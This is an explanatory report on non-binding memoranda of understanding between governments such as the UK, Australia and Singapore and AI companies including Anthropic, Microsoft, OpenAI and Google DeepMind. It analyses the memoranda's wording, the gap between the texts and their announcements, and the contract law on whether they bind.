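# Non-binding memoranda of understanding between governments and AI companies

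## What these memoranda are and who has signed them

A memorandum of understanding (MoU) between a government and an AI company is a short signed document recording what they intend to do together, usually without creating legal duties. Typical subjects are safety research, the use of AI in public services, workforce training and data centres. The United Kingdom has signed at least seven since February 2025, and Australia, Singapore, Canada and Chile have signed others.

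The Australian Government (2026) signed a typical example on 1 April 2026 with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Senator Tim Ayres, Minister for Industry and Innovation and Minister for Science, signed for the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, and chief executive Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic. The memorandum is about 700 words long. The two sides plan technical exchanges on AI risks, a study of AI's economic effects that draws on Anthropic's usage data, and support for start-ups and training. Anthropic also agrees to align its Australian operations with the government's "Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers", voluntary standards released nine days earlier. In a closing note, the parties describe the document as a statement of intent that is "not intended to have legal effect". It gives Anthropic no preference in government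 purchasing, grants or regulatory decisions, and it commits neither side to any later arrangement.

On the same day, but outside the memorandum, Anthropic (2026) announced A$3 million in credits for using its models, split among four Australian research institutions.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a company that builds them, such as Anthropic, is a frontier developer. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. The UK has the AI Security Institute, which was called the AI Safety Institute until the government renamed it around the time of its own deal with Anthropic (ITPro, *UK government signs up Anthropic to improve public services*). The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Japan and Singapore have institutes too. Australia's barely existed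 when Anthropic agreed to work with it. Almost eight weeks after the signing, the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) still described the institute as "currently being established".

Binding regulation is law that imposes duties on companies and lets a public authority or a court enforce them. The European Union's AI Act, which carries fines, is an example. A company that ignores a memorandum like Australia's faces no fine.

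### Four arrangements that resemble a memorandum

A government that wants to buy AI services signs a contract, which sets out what the supplier will provide and on what terms, and either side can enforce it. In October 2026 Anthropic announced a purchasing agreement with the General Services Administration, the agency that buys on behalf of the US federal government. According to Anthropic's *Partnerships* page, the agreement gives government customers a 40% discount on several Claude products. Governments often have both a contract and a memorandum with the same company. When the Australian Government (2026) signed a memorandum with Microsoft on 23 April 2026, the company already had a Volume Sourcing Arrangement, the agreement under which Australian federal agencies buy its products. The memorandum refers to that arrangement but does not change its terms.

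A memorandum can still come before a sale. In the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the UK government and Anthropic agreed to explore how AI could help citizens find government information online. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) later selected Anthropic to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, starting with help for people looking for work. Anthropic describes that project as building on the memorandum. The memorandum included no purchase, and its last line reserves the government's freedom in future purchasing. Even with that disclaimer, it is fair to ask whether a company that has spent months in such talks really competes on equal terms afterwards.

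Under a testing agreement, a company gives a safety institute access to its models on more detailed terms. CAISI signed such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, and they allow evaluation before public release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Memoranda with ministries tend to be looser about access. Singapore's memorandum with Anthropic covers testing and evaluation but gives Singapore no priority access to models before their commercial release, Anthropic's Michael Sellitto said in The Business Times' *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models ‘on soil’ in Singapore*. The distinction is less clear in Britain, where Google DeepMind undertakes in the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) to give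 the AI Security Institute "priority technical access" to its frontier models. The institute also has a separate research memorandum with the company, which it announced in *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*.

An agreement's title is a poor guide to what it is, so a reader has to check who signed it and what access the company gives. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release. Communications of the ACM's *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government* calls these testing agreements memorandums of understanding.

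In a joint pledge, several companies accept the same list of promises. Sixteen did so in May 2024, when they adopted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul that the British and South Korean governments hosted. A memorandum has no more legal force than a joint pledge, but it involves only one company, so the government can shape it around that company's business. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025) has a whole section on defence, and Cohere is a Canadian developer that sells to businesses and governments. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Synthesia on AI opportunities* (2026) is almost entirely about skills training and video learning, and Synthesia makes AI video.

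Two governments can also sign a memorandum with each other, without a company. Britain and Australia signed one in Canberra on 25 May 2026. Their safety institutes will share information on the capabilities of frontier AI, work on common testing methods and possibly exchange staff, according to DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* describes a similar memorandum that the United States and Britain signed in 2024 to develop tests for advanced models.

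### How the practice began

In an early example, Singapore's Smart Nation and Digital Government Group signed a memorandum with Google in 2022. *Google and Singapore Expand Partnership to Accelerate AI Impact*, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) announcement of a successor memorandum, describes the 2022 agreement as Singapore's first public-private partnership to enhance AI innovation. The series of memoranda with frontier developers, however, started in London.

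In January 2025 the UK government launched its AI Opportunities Action Plan, a national strategy for using AI in the economy and the state. In the government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) progress report, the prime minister described the plan's purpose as shaping the change that AI brings as well as responding to it. The memorandum with Anthropic followed on 13 February 2025. DIGIT, a technology news site, links it to the plan through the Sovereign AI unit, which the government formed after the plan's release, but the memorandum does not mention the plan.

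From June 2025 the memoranda are explicitly linked to the plan. Cohere agreed to support two fellowship programmes in line with the plan's goals on talent. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), OpenAI agreed to help find ways to deliver the plan's infrastructure priorities, possibly by taking part in AI Growth Zones, the areas where the government wants data centres built quickly. The memoranda with Google DeepMind and Synthesia also cite the plan, as does the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and ElevenLabs on AI opportunities* (2026), signed with a company that makes synthetic voices. The plan gave officials a list of goals, and each company took up those that suited its products.

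Australia has made signing these memoranda a declared policy. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 commits the government to entering "collaborative arrangements" with leading AI and technology companies. The government presented the Anthropic memorandum as the first arrangement under the plan and the Microsoft one, three weeks later, as the second. Ayres and Charlton (2026) write in *New agreement on AI collaboration with Anthropic* that the country is "open for business", provided that investment fits Australian priorities and values. On its page about the arrangements, the government gives an email address for other companies that want an arrangement and suggests subjects such as AI infrastructure and safety research. It also states there that the arrangements contain no financial commitments or procurement preferences and exist to signal intent and build relationships with industry.

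OpenAI and Google DeepMind both run programmes for partnerships with governments. Chile's memorandum of November 2026 is part of OpenAI for Countries, and the US Department of Commerce supports it through an export programme, according to OpenAI. Google DeepMind's programme, National Partnerships for AI, includes its work in Singapore. So governments do not always initiate these memoranda, and the companies probably account for some of the resemblance between memoranda in distant countries.

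### Memoranda signed up to November 2026

Governments have also signed memoranda outside the two national plans. Two Canadian ministers signed with Cohere in August 2025 to explore the use of AI in federal operations (Government of Canada, *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence*, 2025). Singapore signed with both OpenAI and Google on 20 May 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore signs first Memorandum of Understanding with OpenAI*, 2026; w.media, *Google and Singapore ink MOU to deploy frontier AI at scale*, 2026). It signed with Microsoft in June and Anthropic in October (CNA, *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government*). Australia's Home Affairs minister signed a second memorandum with Microsoft, on cyber security. The announcement came without funding, timelines or reporting obligations, according to the trade magazine IDM's *Canberra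 And Microsoft Align on Digital Resilience*.

| Country | Company | Date | Signing ministry or body | Subjects | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Google | 2022 | Smart Nation and Digital Government Group | AI innovation | MDDI |
| UK | Anthropic | 13 Feb 2025 | DSIT | Public services, security research, supply chain, start-ups, data on AI use | UK government |
| UK | NVIDIA | 9 June 2025 | DSIT | University research on AI in telecoms networks | UK government |
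| UK | Cohere | 16 June 2025 (published) | DSIT | Public services, talent, AI security, defence | UK government |
| UK | OpenAI | 21 July 2025 (published) | DSIT | Public and private adoption, infrastructure, exchange of technical information | UK government |
| Canada | Cohere | 19 Aug 2025 | Ministers for AI and Digital Innovation and for Government Transformation, Public Works and Procurement | AI in federal operations, the domestic AI industry | Government of Canada |
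| UK | Google DeepMind | 11 Dec 2025 (published) | DSIT | Public services, science, AI security; runs for 36 months | UK government |
| Australia | Anthropic | 1 Apr 2026 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Safety, economic effects, data centres, skills, public service | Australian Government |
| Australia | Microsoft | 23 Apr 2026 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Investment, data centres, energy, safety, cyber security, skills | Australian Government |
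| Singapore | OpenAI | 20 May 2026 | MDDI | Applied AI innovation | MDDI |
| Singapore | Google | 20 May 2026 | MDDI | Health, education, workforce, enterprise, security | w.media |
| UK | ElevenLabs | 8 June 2026 (published) | DSIT | Accessible public services, research on synthetic voices, skills | UK government |
| UK | Synthesia | 8 June 2026 (published) | DSIT | Workforce skills, video learning | UK government |
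| Australia | Microsoft | 9 June 2026 | Minister for Home Affairs and Cyber Security | Cyber security, secure cloud, critical infrastructure | IDM |
| Singapore | Microsoft | June 2026 | Infocomm Media Development Authority | AI safety and security | CNA |
| Singapore | Anthropic | 13 Oct 2026 | MDDI | Safety, model evaluation, adoption, incident response | CNA |
| Chile | OpenAI | Nov 2026 | Ministry of Science, Technology, Knowledge and Innovation | Public administration, civil servants' skills, start-ups | OpenAI |

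Seventeen is a minimum because the table leaves out South Korea, Japan, India, mainland Europe, the Gulf states and Africa, where governments may well have signed similar documents. Three entries rest on press reports alone: Australia's second memorandum with Microsoft, and Singapore's memoranda with Microsoft and Anthropic. Where the table gives a publication date, the memorandum may have been signed slightly earlier. The date on the Synthesia text, 8 June 2025, looks like a typing error because the government published the text a full year later. The published OpenAI text has no signatures, but Jackson (2025), in *UK Deepens Ties With OpenAI to Compete With US and China*, identified the signatories as Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

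Press counts of the British memoranda are too low, partly because journalists count different things. In *UK government strikes deal with OpenAI*, Bathgate counted the OpenAI deal as the third "major big tech partnership" of 2025, after one with Anthropic and one with Google Cloud on ageing public-sector computer systems. That count omits Cohere and the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and NVIDIA* (2025), under which the chip maker supports telecoms research at universities. The Next Web's *The UK just signed an AI deal with ElevenLabs* counts ElevenLabs as the fifth frontier AI company with such a deal. It includes NVIDIA but omits Cohere and Synthesia, whose memorandum the government published on the same day as the ElevenLabs one. Neither ElevenLabs nor Synthesia is a frontier developer, if that means a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models.

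The UK and Australian industry departments publish their memoranda in full. Chile's government described its memorandum with OpenAI as non-binding and free of any commitment to invest or buy, but Chilean media reported that it had not released the details, according to ABC Color's *Gobierno de Kast firma acuerdo con OpenAI y genera dudas* (2026). Gael Yeomans, a member of Congress who leads the opposition Frente Amplio party, formally asked the science minister for the text. She objected in particular to a joint committee of officials and company staff that will set priorities and choose the first agencies and uses, because a supplier would help define the state's needs before any tender.

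## What the documents say, clause by clause

A memorandum usually opens with a preamble, which may describe the two sides' shared hopes for AI. The operative paragraphs then record what a signatory will do, intends to do or may explore. A reader can judge how much an operative paragraph promises by checking who acts, which verb it uses, what the action applies to, and whether it sets a deadline, requires evidence and states a consequence for failure.

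None of Australia's memoranda with Anthropic and Microsoft, or Britain's with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, contains a sentence like this one: "The company will give the safety institute access to each new frontier model 30 days before release, and the institute will report every June on whether the company did so." Such a sentence would let anybody tell by July whether the company had kept its word, though it sets no penalty for failing to.

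The verb in a clause usually matters most. If a company "will" do something concrete, it has made a promise it can break. "Intends to" only describes a plan, which may change. "Will explore" is weaker than it looks, because holding a discussion is enough to fulfil it, whatever the outcome. If a company "may" do something, it can act or not act without contradicting the text. "Recognises" and "welcomes" only express an attitude.

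### Australia's memorandum with Anthropic

The memorandum between the Australian Government and Anthropic has nine operative paragraphs, numbered 2.1 to 5.3. Four are full sentences with Anthropic as the subject. The other five are fragments, such as "Forecasting infrastructure needs for frontier AI development", that take their subject and main verb from the words "the parties intend to cooperate" in paragraph 1.4. The Economic Index in paragraph 3.1 is a set of statistics that Anthropic draws from anonymised conversations with Claude.

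| Paragraph | Who acts | Verb | Object | What an outsider could look for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Both parties | Intend "technical exchanges and collaborations" | Shared understanding of AI capabilities and risks, with safety institutes including Australia's | Meetings or joint papers |
| 2.2 | Anthropic | "Will also explore opportunities" | A larger presence in Australia; work with universities, including on AI safety | An office, a research partnership |
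| 3.1 | Both parties | Intend to examine, "drawing on" the Economic Index | AI's economic and social effects, especially in natural resources, agriculture, healthcare and financial services | A study |
| 3.2 | Anthropic | "Recognises"; "welcomes opportunities to engage" | Planning of energy supply and transmission | Nothing: the paragraph describes an attitude |
| 3.3 | Anthropic | "Supports"; "will align" | Its Australian operations | A comparison of those operations with the data centre expectations |
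| 4.1 | Both parties | Intend to forecast and collaborate | Infrastructure needs for frontier AI in Australia and the region | A forecast |
| 5.1 | Both parties | Intend to power and support; "could include" | Start-ups, research, education and skills | Programmes with the National AI Centre or the Future Skills Organisation |
| 5.2 | Anthropic | "Intends to take steps towards ensuring"; "will promote and support" | Local benefits from access to its infrastructure; workers' skills | Terms of access, training courses |
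| 5.3 | Both parties | Intend to "explore opportunities" | Use of AI in the public service | A trial or a training scheme |

None of the nine paragraphs sets a deadline or a quantity, requires anyone to report on progress, or specifies a consequence for failure. The last column is a guess at what evidence might exist, since the parties did not agree on any.

Paragraph 3.3 contains the firmest commitment in the memorandum. Under it, Anthropic "will align" with the government's data centre expectations, which are public, so anybody can compare the company's conduct with them. But it is unclear what the phrase "its Australian operations" covers. In a brief that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released under freedom of information law, officials told ministers that the United States was so far the only country where Anthropic was building its own data centres. If the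 phrase excludes space that Anthropic buys in other companies' data centres, the paragraph will apply to no data centre until Anthropic builds one in Australia.

Anthropic had nearly satisfied paragraph 2.2 on the day it signed. The company was already preparing to open a Sydney office, according to its announcement, and it announced its credits for Australian research institutions the same day. Unless the negotiations prompted the office and the credits, paragraph 2.2 added little that would not have happened without the memorandum.

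Paragraph 5.2 is weaker still, since it records only Anthropic's intention to take steps "towards" benefiting local researchers. Paragraph 5.3 contains the document's most ambitious phrase, "ensuring Anthropic models reflect democratic values", but only in a list of examples that follows "explore opportunities". The parties do not define those values or name anyone who would check a model against them.

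Anthropic acts alone in four of the nine paragraphs, and the government in none. But most of what Anthropic does alone is explore, welcome and intend, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean the government bargained well.

Officials explained the loose wording by telling ministers that the memorandum would operate like a "head agreement", an outline that the parties fill in later with more detailed agreements, for instance on AI safety or the public service's use of AI. On that view, the outline itself doesn't need deadlines. But the brief says only that departments would "possibly" negotiate those agreements, and the memorandum sets no date by which anyone must start.

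### Australia's memorandum with Microsoft

The Australian Government's memorandum with Microsoft is longer, with eleven operative paragraphs, all written in full sentences. On data centres, Microsoft "supports and commits to meeting" the government's expectations. That is firmer than Anthropic's "will align", because a company can claim to be aligned with a standard it meets only in part. The next sentence weakens the commitment, because there Microsoft's global approach "is consistent with" the expectations and the company "will continue to align" its operations. Microsoft thus assessed its own compliance, and a minister signed the assessment one month after the government released the expectations.

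The word "continue" appears in six of the eleven paragraphs. Microsoft will continue to invest, support start-ups, work with the public service and train workers. These undertakings are more believable than Anthropic's because Microsoft already has a record of doing these things, but for the same reason they show less about what the memorandum changed.

Anthropic recognises that energy supply matters, whereas Microsoft "will help to strengthen" it, with a focus on "additional firmed renewables" (wind and solar power with storage or other backup to keep supply steady). The word "additional" matters because a company can also buy power from existing wind farms. Microsoft's memorandum doesn't specify an amount of power. It mentions $5 billion and the year 2030, but neither is part of a new promise to Australia. Microsoft announced the $5 billion investment in 2023, and 2030 is the year by which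 it aims to be carbon negative worldwide.

Paragraph 3.3 of the Microsoft text has the most specific research topic in either Australian memorandum. Microsoft "intends to collaborate" with the AI Safety Institute on how people come to rely on AI systems, including emotional dependency on companion chatbots (programs that act as a friend or partner), to help design safeguards, particularly for young people. "Intends to" is weaker than the wording in the paragraph on the institute's other work, where Microsoft "will engage" in technical exchanges, but those exchanges cover subjects as broad as "frontier AI capabilities" and "associated risks".

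The memoranda differ in which corporate entity is the party. In the draft that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released in a separate file of Microsoft papers, the party is Microsoft Pty Limited, the Australian subsidiary. The parent, Microsoft Corporation, appears only in the closing note, which says the subsidiary "may work with" it "where appropriate". The draft therefore contains no undertaking from the parent to Australia's institute, even for things that only the parent can provide. Anthropic's memorandum names Anthropic PBC, which builds the models, and its chief executive signed it.

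Paragraph 3.4 was soon followed by a further agreement. In it, Microsoft undertakes to continue cooperating with the Department of Home Affairs on digital resilience, the ability of computer systems to withstand attacks and failures. *Microsoft & Australia sign digital resilience deal* (Tarre, 2026) reported that the Home Affairs memorandum of June 2026 is on the same subject. According to the brief for ministers, Home Affairs was already negotiating that memorandum in April, so paragraph 3.4 recorded work in progress.

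### Britain's memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The sections of the UK government's memorandum with OpenAI make a general statement with "will" and then give the details with "may". For example, OpenAI and the government "will collaborate to improve understanding of capabilities and security risks", which "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information, joint research and new safeguards. Four of the seven operative paragraphs contain "may", and the word precedes nearly everything specific in the document.

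OpenAI's work with the government on infrastructure "may include exploring" its participation in AI Growth Zones. The words "may" and "exploring" allow OpenAI to decline to join any zone, or even to discuss one, without departing from the text. Its only firm undertaking on infrastructure is to work with officials "to identify potential routes" to the government's goals.

The UK government's memorandum with Anthropic, from five months earlier, is the shortest of the five. The parties "are collaborating to explore" how AI could help citizens find information online, and they list further "opportunities" in science, supply chains, start-ups and economic data. Unlike both Australian texts, it includes an undertaking by the government alone, which "will prioritize" public needs, privacy and trust in the online project. These principles are sensible, but they are so general that almost any project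 could probably claim to meet them.

Google DeepMind gave more than the other two companies. Under its memorandum with the UK government, British scientists "will receive priority access" to named AI tools for research, among them AlphaGenome, which analyses DNA, and WeatherNext, which forecasts the weather. The AI Security Institute is to have priority access to the company's frontier models. The parties do not specify whether the institute gets access before the public, other governments or other researchers, how long the access lasts, or whether it begins before a model's release.

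The same document has plenty of softer wording. Google DeepMind "may offer" engineers to government departments, and it "will seek to develop" a version of its Gemini model that follows England's national curriculum. The separate research memorandum covers safety work in more detail. In it, the UK AI Security Institute and the company agree on joint publications and shared access to data. They also name two research topics, AI's effect on the economy and the monitoring of chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers).

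All five memoranda deal with a safety institute, so the wording on that subject shows the differences best.

| Memorandum | Wording on the safety institute | Firmest undertaking in the whole text | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia–Anthropic | The parties intend "technical exchanges and collaborations" | Anthropic "will align" its Australian operations with the data centre expectations | Not stated |
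| Australia–Microsoft | Microsoft "will engage in technical exchanges and collaborative research" | Microsoft "commits to meeting" the data centre expectations | Not stated |
| UK–Anthropic | The parties "will continue their research collaboration" | The same research collaboration | Not stated |
| UK–OpenAI | Joint work "may include expanding the existing partnership" | The parties "will collaborate" to understand and reduce security risks | Not stated |
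| UK–Google DeepMind | The company provides "priority technical access to its frontier models" | Priority access, for the institute and for British scientists | 36 months |

All five texts end by disclaiming legal force, so the choice of verb probably matters little in court, but it does matter in politics. If Microsoft opened a data centre that fell short of the expectations, a minister or a newspaper could quote the company's own commitment back to it. If OpenAI never built anything in an AI Growth Zone, critics could call the memorandum empty, but they could not say that OpenAI had broken it.

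However, the six questions measure what a company could be blamed for, not what it will do, and a memorandum's wording is a poor predictor of results. The British memorandum with Anthropic has some of the vaguest verbs of the five, yet the GOV.UK assistant that Anthropic is helping to build is among the most concrete things to have followed any of them.

### What the announcements added

Few people read a memorandum, even a short one. Most learn about it from a press release or news story, which often differs from the text.

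Anthropic wrote that under its Australian memorandum it "will share our findings" on the capabilities and risks of its models and take part in "joint safety and security evaluations". Paragraph 2.1 contains neither phrase and refers only to "technical exchanges and collaborations". "Collaborations" could include joint evaluations, so the company's account adds to the text without contradicting it. Anthropic also compared the arrangement to its work with institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan, where, it wrote, early access had helped governments. The Australian text does not mention access. The company also announced that it would share Economic Index data with the government, but paragraph 3.1 has the parties "drawing on" the index, which anyone can do with a public report.

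*Australia, Anthropic sign AI safety & research deal* (Tarre, 2026), a trade news story, then repeated the additions, listing shared findings and joint evaluations among the contents of the arrangement. Someone who read only that story would think that the memorandum gave Australia an undertaking on evaluations. The government did not sign Anthropic's blog post, and the company can change the post whenever it likes, although one could fairly argue that a public promise in the company's own name is worth at least as much as a vague paragraph.

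Ministers embellished as well. In the release by Ayres and Charlton announcing the Anthropic memorandum, Tim Ayres said that the two sides were "securing investment into Australia's energy grid". In paragraph 3.2, Anthropic only welcomes opportunities to engage on infrastructure planning. The brief to ministers from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources may explain the difference. It records that Anthropic had promised in the United States to pay its share of transmission and power generation costs, and that it "extends this commitment to Australia". That would be worth more to Australian households than anything in paragraph 3.2, but it is missing from both the memorandum and Anthropic's announcement, so the public cannot easily hold the company to it.

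The largest gap concerns Microsoft's investment. On 23 April 2026 the company announced that it would invest A$25 billion, which it described as "underpinned by" the memorandum, according to Digital Watch's *Microsoft commits A$25 billion to expand AI and cloud in Australia*. In their release, *New agreement on AI collaboration with Microsoft*, ministers Ayres and Charlton welcomed the sum alongside the signing. In the memorandum, Microsoft "intends to continue investing", and the only figure is the older $5 billion. The new sum probably could not have been in the text because, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources's brief, ministers were to sign before a meeting at which Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, would tell them the total. Officials were expecting A$10 billion to A$20 billion.

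Governments sometimes understate a memorandum too. In its signed memorandum with Australia, Microsoft commits to meeting the expectations in its Australian operations, which have existed for more than 40 years. The ministers' release described this as a commitment to align "any future Australian operations", which could exclude existing data centres. The ministers used the same phrase for Anthropic, where it fits better. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote on its web page that Microsoft "intends to" align with the expectations, which is weaker still.

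The British announcements show both habits. Anthropic wrote in February 2025 that its collaboration "will also establish best practices" for AI in the public sector, whereas the aim in the memorandum is to "advance" them. OpenAI (2025) stayed closer to its memorandum, describing the contents as "non-binding commitments to explore" and listing them in much the same words, but it left out justice and defence, which the memorandum gives as possible areas of work. In the same announcement, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the partnership would see OpenAI "creating high-paid tech jobs" and "driving investment in infrastructure", but the memorandum contains no undertaking on either.

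Governments and companies do not always mention that a memorandum is non-binding when they announce it. OpenAI said so in the body of its announcement. DSIT (2025) put the disclaimer for the Google DeepMind memorandum in the notes to editors at the end of its press release. The two Australian ministerial releases and Anthropic's two announcements leave it out, although the Australian department's web page on the Microsoft memorandum includes it.

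Announcements can also be as cautious as the texts. In August 2026, South Australia's premier, Peter Malinauskas, signed a memorandum with OpenAI, apparently the first between an Australian state and a major AI company. According to Country News' *Premier pens deal with ChatGPT developer on US trip*, he promised that "any initiative taken forward" would be human-led, which leaves open whether any will go ahead.

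### What is missing

Agreements that people expect to manage, and not only to announce, tend to have some housekeeping clauses. Seven matter here:

- a term, which fixes how long the agreement lasts
- a review date
- a named contact on each side
- a progress report
- an exit clause, which fixes how a party leaves
- a process for settling disputes
- incident notification, the duty to tell a government or an affected body that an AI system has caused or nearly caused harm

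Australia's memoranda with Anthropic and Microsoft have none of the seven, and neither do Britain's with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Google DeepMind memorandum has a term but lacks the other six. It also has some features of a formal contract that the others lack, such as the parties' postal addresses and a rule against processing personal data between them without a data-sharing agreement.

Some omissions matter little. Either side can walk away from a document without legal force, so an exit clause would add little beyond a notice period, and a dispute clause would have little to settle. The lack of an end date does more harm than it seems to, because the agreement never comes up for renewal, when somebody would have to ask what the last few years produced. Without deadlines, no commitment can be overdue. The closest thing to a review in the Microsoft memorandum is that work with the public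 service runs through the governance framework of the company's existing purchasing agreement. The other ten paragraphs have no such arrangement.

Without progress reports, outsiders depend on what the parties choose to publish and on freedom of information requests. The Australian requests were useful, but the department blacked out many pages of the files on both companies, including much of its advice to ministers.

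The most important omission for safety is a requirement to report incidents. The parties could raise incidents during the "technical exchanges" that the Australian memoranda describe, and Google DeepMind's exchanges with the British institute are to cover "emerging security risks", but nobody has to report an incident. If Anthropic learned that one of its models had caused serious harm in Australia, it could choose not to tell the government without breaching any of the nine operative paragraphs.

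## What "not legally binding" means in law

Calling a document a "memorandum of understanding" does not determine whether it is a contract. Judges in England and Australia look at what the parties agreed and how they behaved. Australian judges have decided that parties made a contract at a meeting that left no minutes, and that a signed paper for the sale of a farm was not a contract. The disclaimers at the end of the AI memoranda are strong evidence that the parties made no contract, but they don't remove every legal consequence.

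### How a court recognises a contract

The High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, listed the requirements for a contract in *Ermogenous v Greek Orthodox Community of SA* (2002). The parties must be identifiable, the terms must be certain, each side must generally give something in exchange for the other's promise, and both must intend to create a legal duty. English courts have the same requirements.

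Terms are certain if a judge can work out what each side has to do. A promise to sell a named farm for £17,500 is certain enough, but a promise to "work together" is not, because nobody could say when a party had broken it.

Lawyers call the exchange "consideration", and the leading Australian case on it involved a government. In 1946, Australia still controlled the price of woollen goods, but raw wool was returning to open auction. To protect manufacturers, the government announced that it would subsidise the wool they bought for the home market. One manufacturer bought wool between April and June 1948, did not receive the subsidy, and sued for £108,871. In *Australian Woollen Mills Pty. Ltd. v. The Commonwealth* (1954), the High Court of Australia found no contract, because the government had not offered the money as the price of buying wool or asked anyone to buy it. The judges gave the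 example of a man in Sydney who tells a man in Melbourne, "I will pay you £1,000 on your arrival in Sydney". If the second man makes the trip the next day, he has no claim on those facts alone, since he may have been going anyway.

The judges also gave weight to the fact that the announcements came from a government managing prices with public money, and that the officials who wrote the letters had no power to commit the state to spending "a single penny". The Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Australia, upheld the decision in *Australian Woollen Mills Pty. Ltd. v. The Commonwealth* (1955).

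The last requirement, intention, depends on what the parties' words and conduct would convey to an observer, not on their private thoughts. In *Ermogenous*, a Greek community organisation in Adelaide told an archbishop in 1970 that it would pay him much as it paid a priest. It did so for more than 23 years, deducted income tax and gave him certificates that described him as its employee. A lower court ruled against him after starting from the idea that a contract with a minister of religion should not be presumed. The High Court allowed his appeal and doubted that presumptions are much use on this question. English judges still presume that businesses intend their agreements to bind, unless the party that denies it can show otherwise.

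A clear disclaimer is enough to show that the parties did not intend to be legally bound. Rose and Frank, an American company, sold the carbon paper of the English firm Crompton under an arrangement that the parties described as a record of their intentions and not a "formal or legal agreement". Crompton ended it early, and Rose and Frank sued. In 1924, in *Rose and Frank and Co v JR Crompton and Bros Ltd*, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that judges must give effect to such a clause whatever the parties' reason for including it. A party that breaks such an arrangement loses reputation, but the other side recovers nothing. Parties are free not to make a contract, but if they make one, they can't simply bar the courts from hearing disputes about it.

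Businesses often sign an outline before their lawyers draft the full contract, and courts then have to decide whether the outline is binding. The High Court of Australia's *Masters v. Cameron* (1954) is the standard authority. If the parties have settled everything and only want a fuller written contract, the outline binds them at once. If they have settled everything but made one step, such as payment, conditional on the formal document, they must produce the document and then perform. If they intend no bargain until they sign the formal contract, either can withdraw.

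In that case, Violet Cameron signed a paper agreeing to sell her farm to Norman Masters, subject to a formal contract acceptable to her solicitors. The paper named the property, the price and the date of possession. Masters then altered the house, sowed seed and put up a tank, while Cameron sold her sheep and bought a house in Perth. Masters later ran short of money and withdrew, and the court held that there had never been a contract.

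Courts still apply these principles to businesses. Hawker Pacific, an aviation company, relied on quotations from a software firm, Cirrus, in its bid to provide military training aircraft in New Zealand. In 2015 Hawker Pacific assured Cirrus that it would not use Cirrus's proposal to win the work and then replace the firm. Cirrus later claimed that the two companies had reached a binding agreement in late 2016. In *Cirrus Real Time Processing Systems Pty Ltd v Jet Aviation Australia* (2025), three judges of the Federal Court of Australia dismissed Cirrus's appeal. Justice Derrington agreed with the trial judge that the companies' messages and conduct did not show an intention to be legally bound.

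### The tests applied to Australia's memorandum with Anthropic

The memorandum that the Australian Government (2026) signed with Anthropic easily meets one requirement, since the parties are the Commonwealth of Australia and Anthropic PBC, but it does badly on the others.

Most of its terms are too vague to enforce. A judge could not say how many "technical exchanges" would be enough, or when Anthropic had explored its opportunities sufficiently. Paragraph 3.3, on data centres, comes closest to certainty, but a judge would still have to decide which operations the parties meant and how far those operations could depart from the published expectations and still count as aligned.

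The government also did not clearly offer anything in exchange. It commits to nothing on its own, and the closing note rules out preference in purchasing, grants and regulatory decisions, the benefits a company would be most likely to bargain for. The judges' example of the trip to Sydney applies to Anthropic's new office there. The company announced the office three weeks before it signed, so it could hardly be opening the office in exchange for a government promise.

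The parties state in the closing note that they do not intend the document to have legal effect, which settles the question of intention. After *Rose and Frank*, an English judge would have to respect that statement, and an Australian judge looking for the parties' intention in their words would almost certainly reach the same result. Looser language elsewhere would not cancel a signed disclaimer. Ayres and Charlton called paragraph 3.3 a "commitment by Anthropic", and officials describe the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) as "an agreement" on its web page, but these are ordinary uses of the words.

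A lawyer might still worry that *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (2026), an Australian Government brief for ministers, compares the memorandum to a "head agreement". Some head agreements in business are binding, and judges use *Masters v Cameron* to decide which ones. But Cameron and Masters had agreed on every essential term and still had no contract, whereas Australia and Anthropic agreed on almost none. They also stated that the memorandum commits neither of them to future arrangements, so neither could sue the other for refusing to negotiate the detailed agreements that officials had in mind.

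The UK government and OpenAI describe their memorandum as "voluntary, not legally binding", and a court would presumably agree. No court appears to have ruled on a memorandum between a government and an AI company.

### Why governments want the disclaimer too

A government has good reasons to avoid binding itself in a memorandum. One is the rule against fettering discretion, under which a public authority cannot promise away its freedom to use its powers as the public interest later requires.

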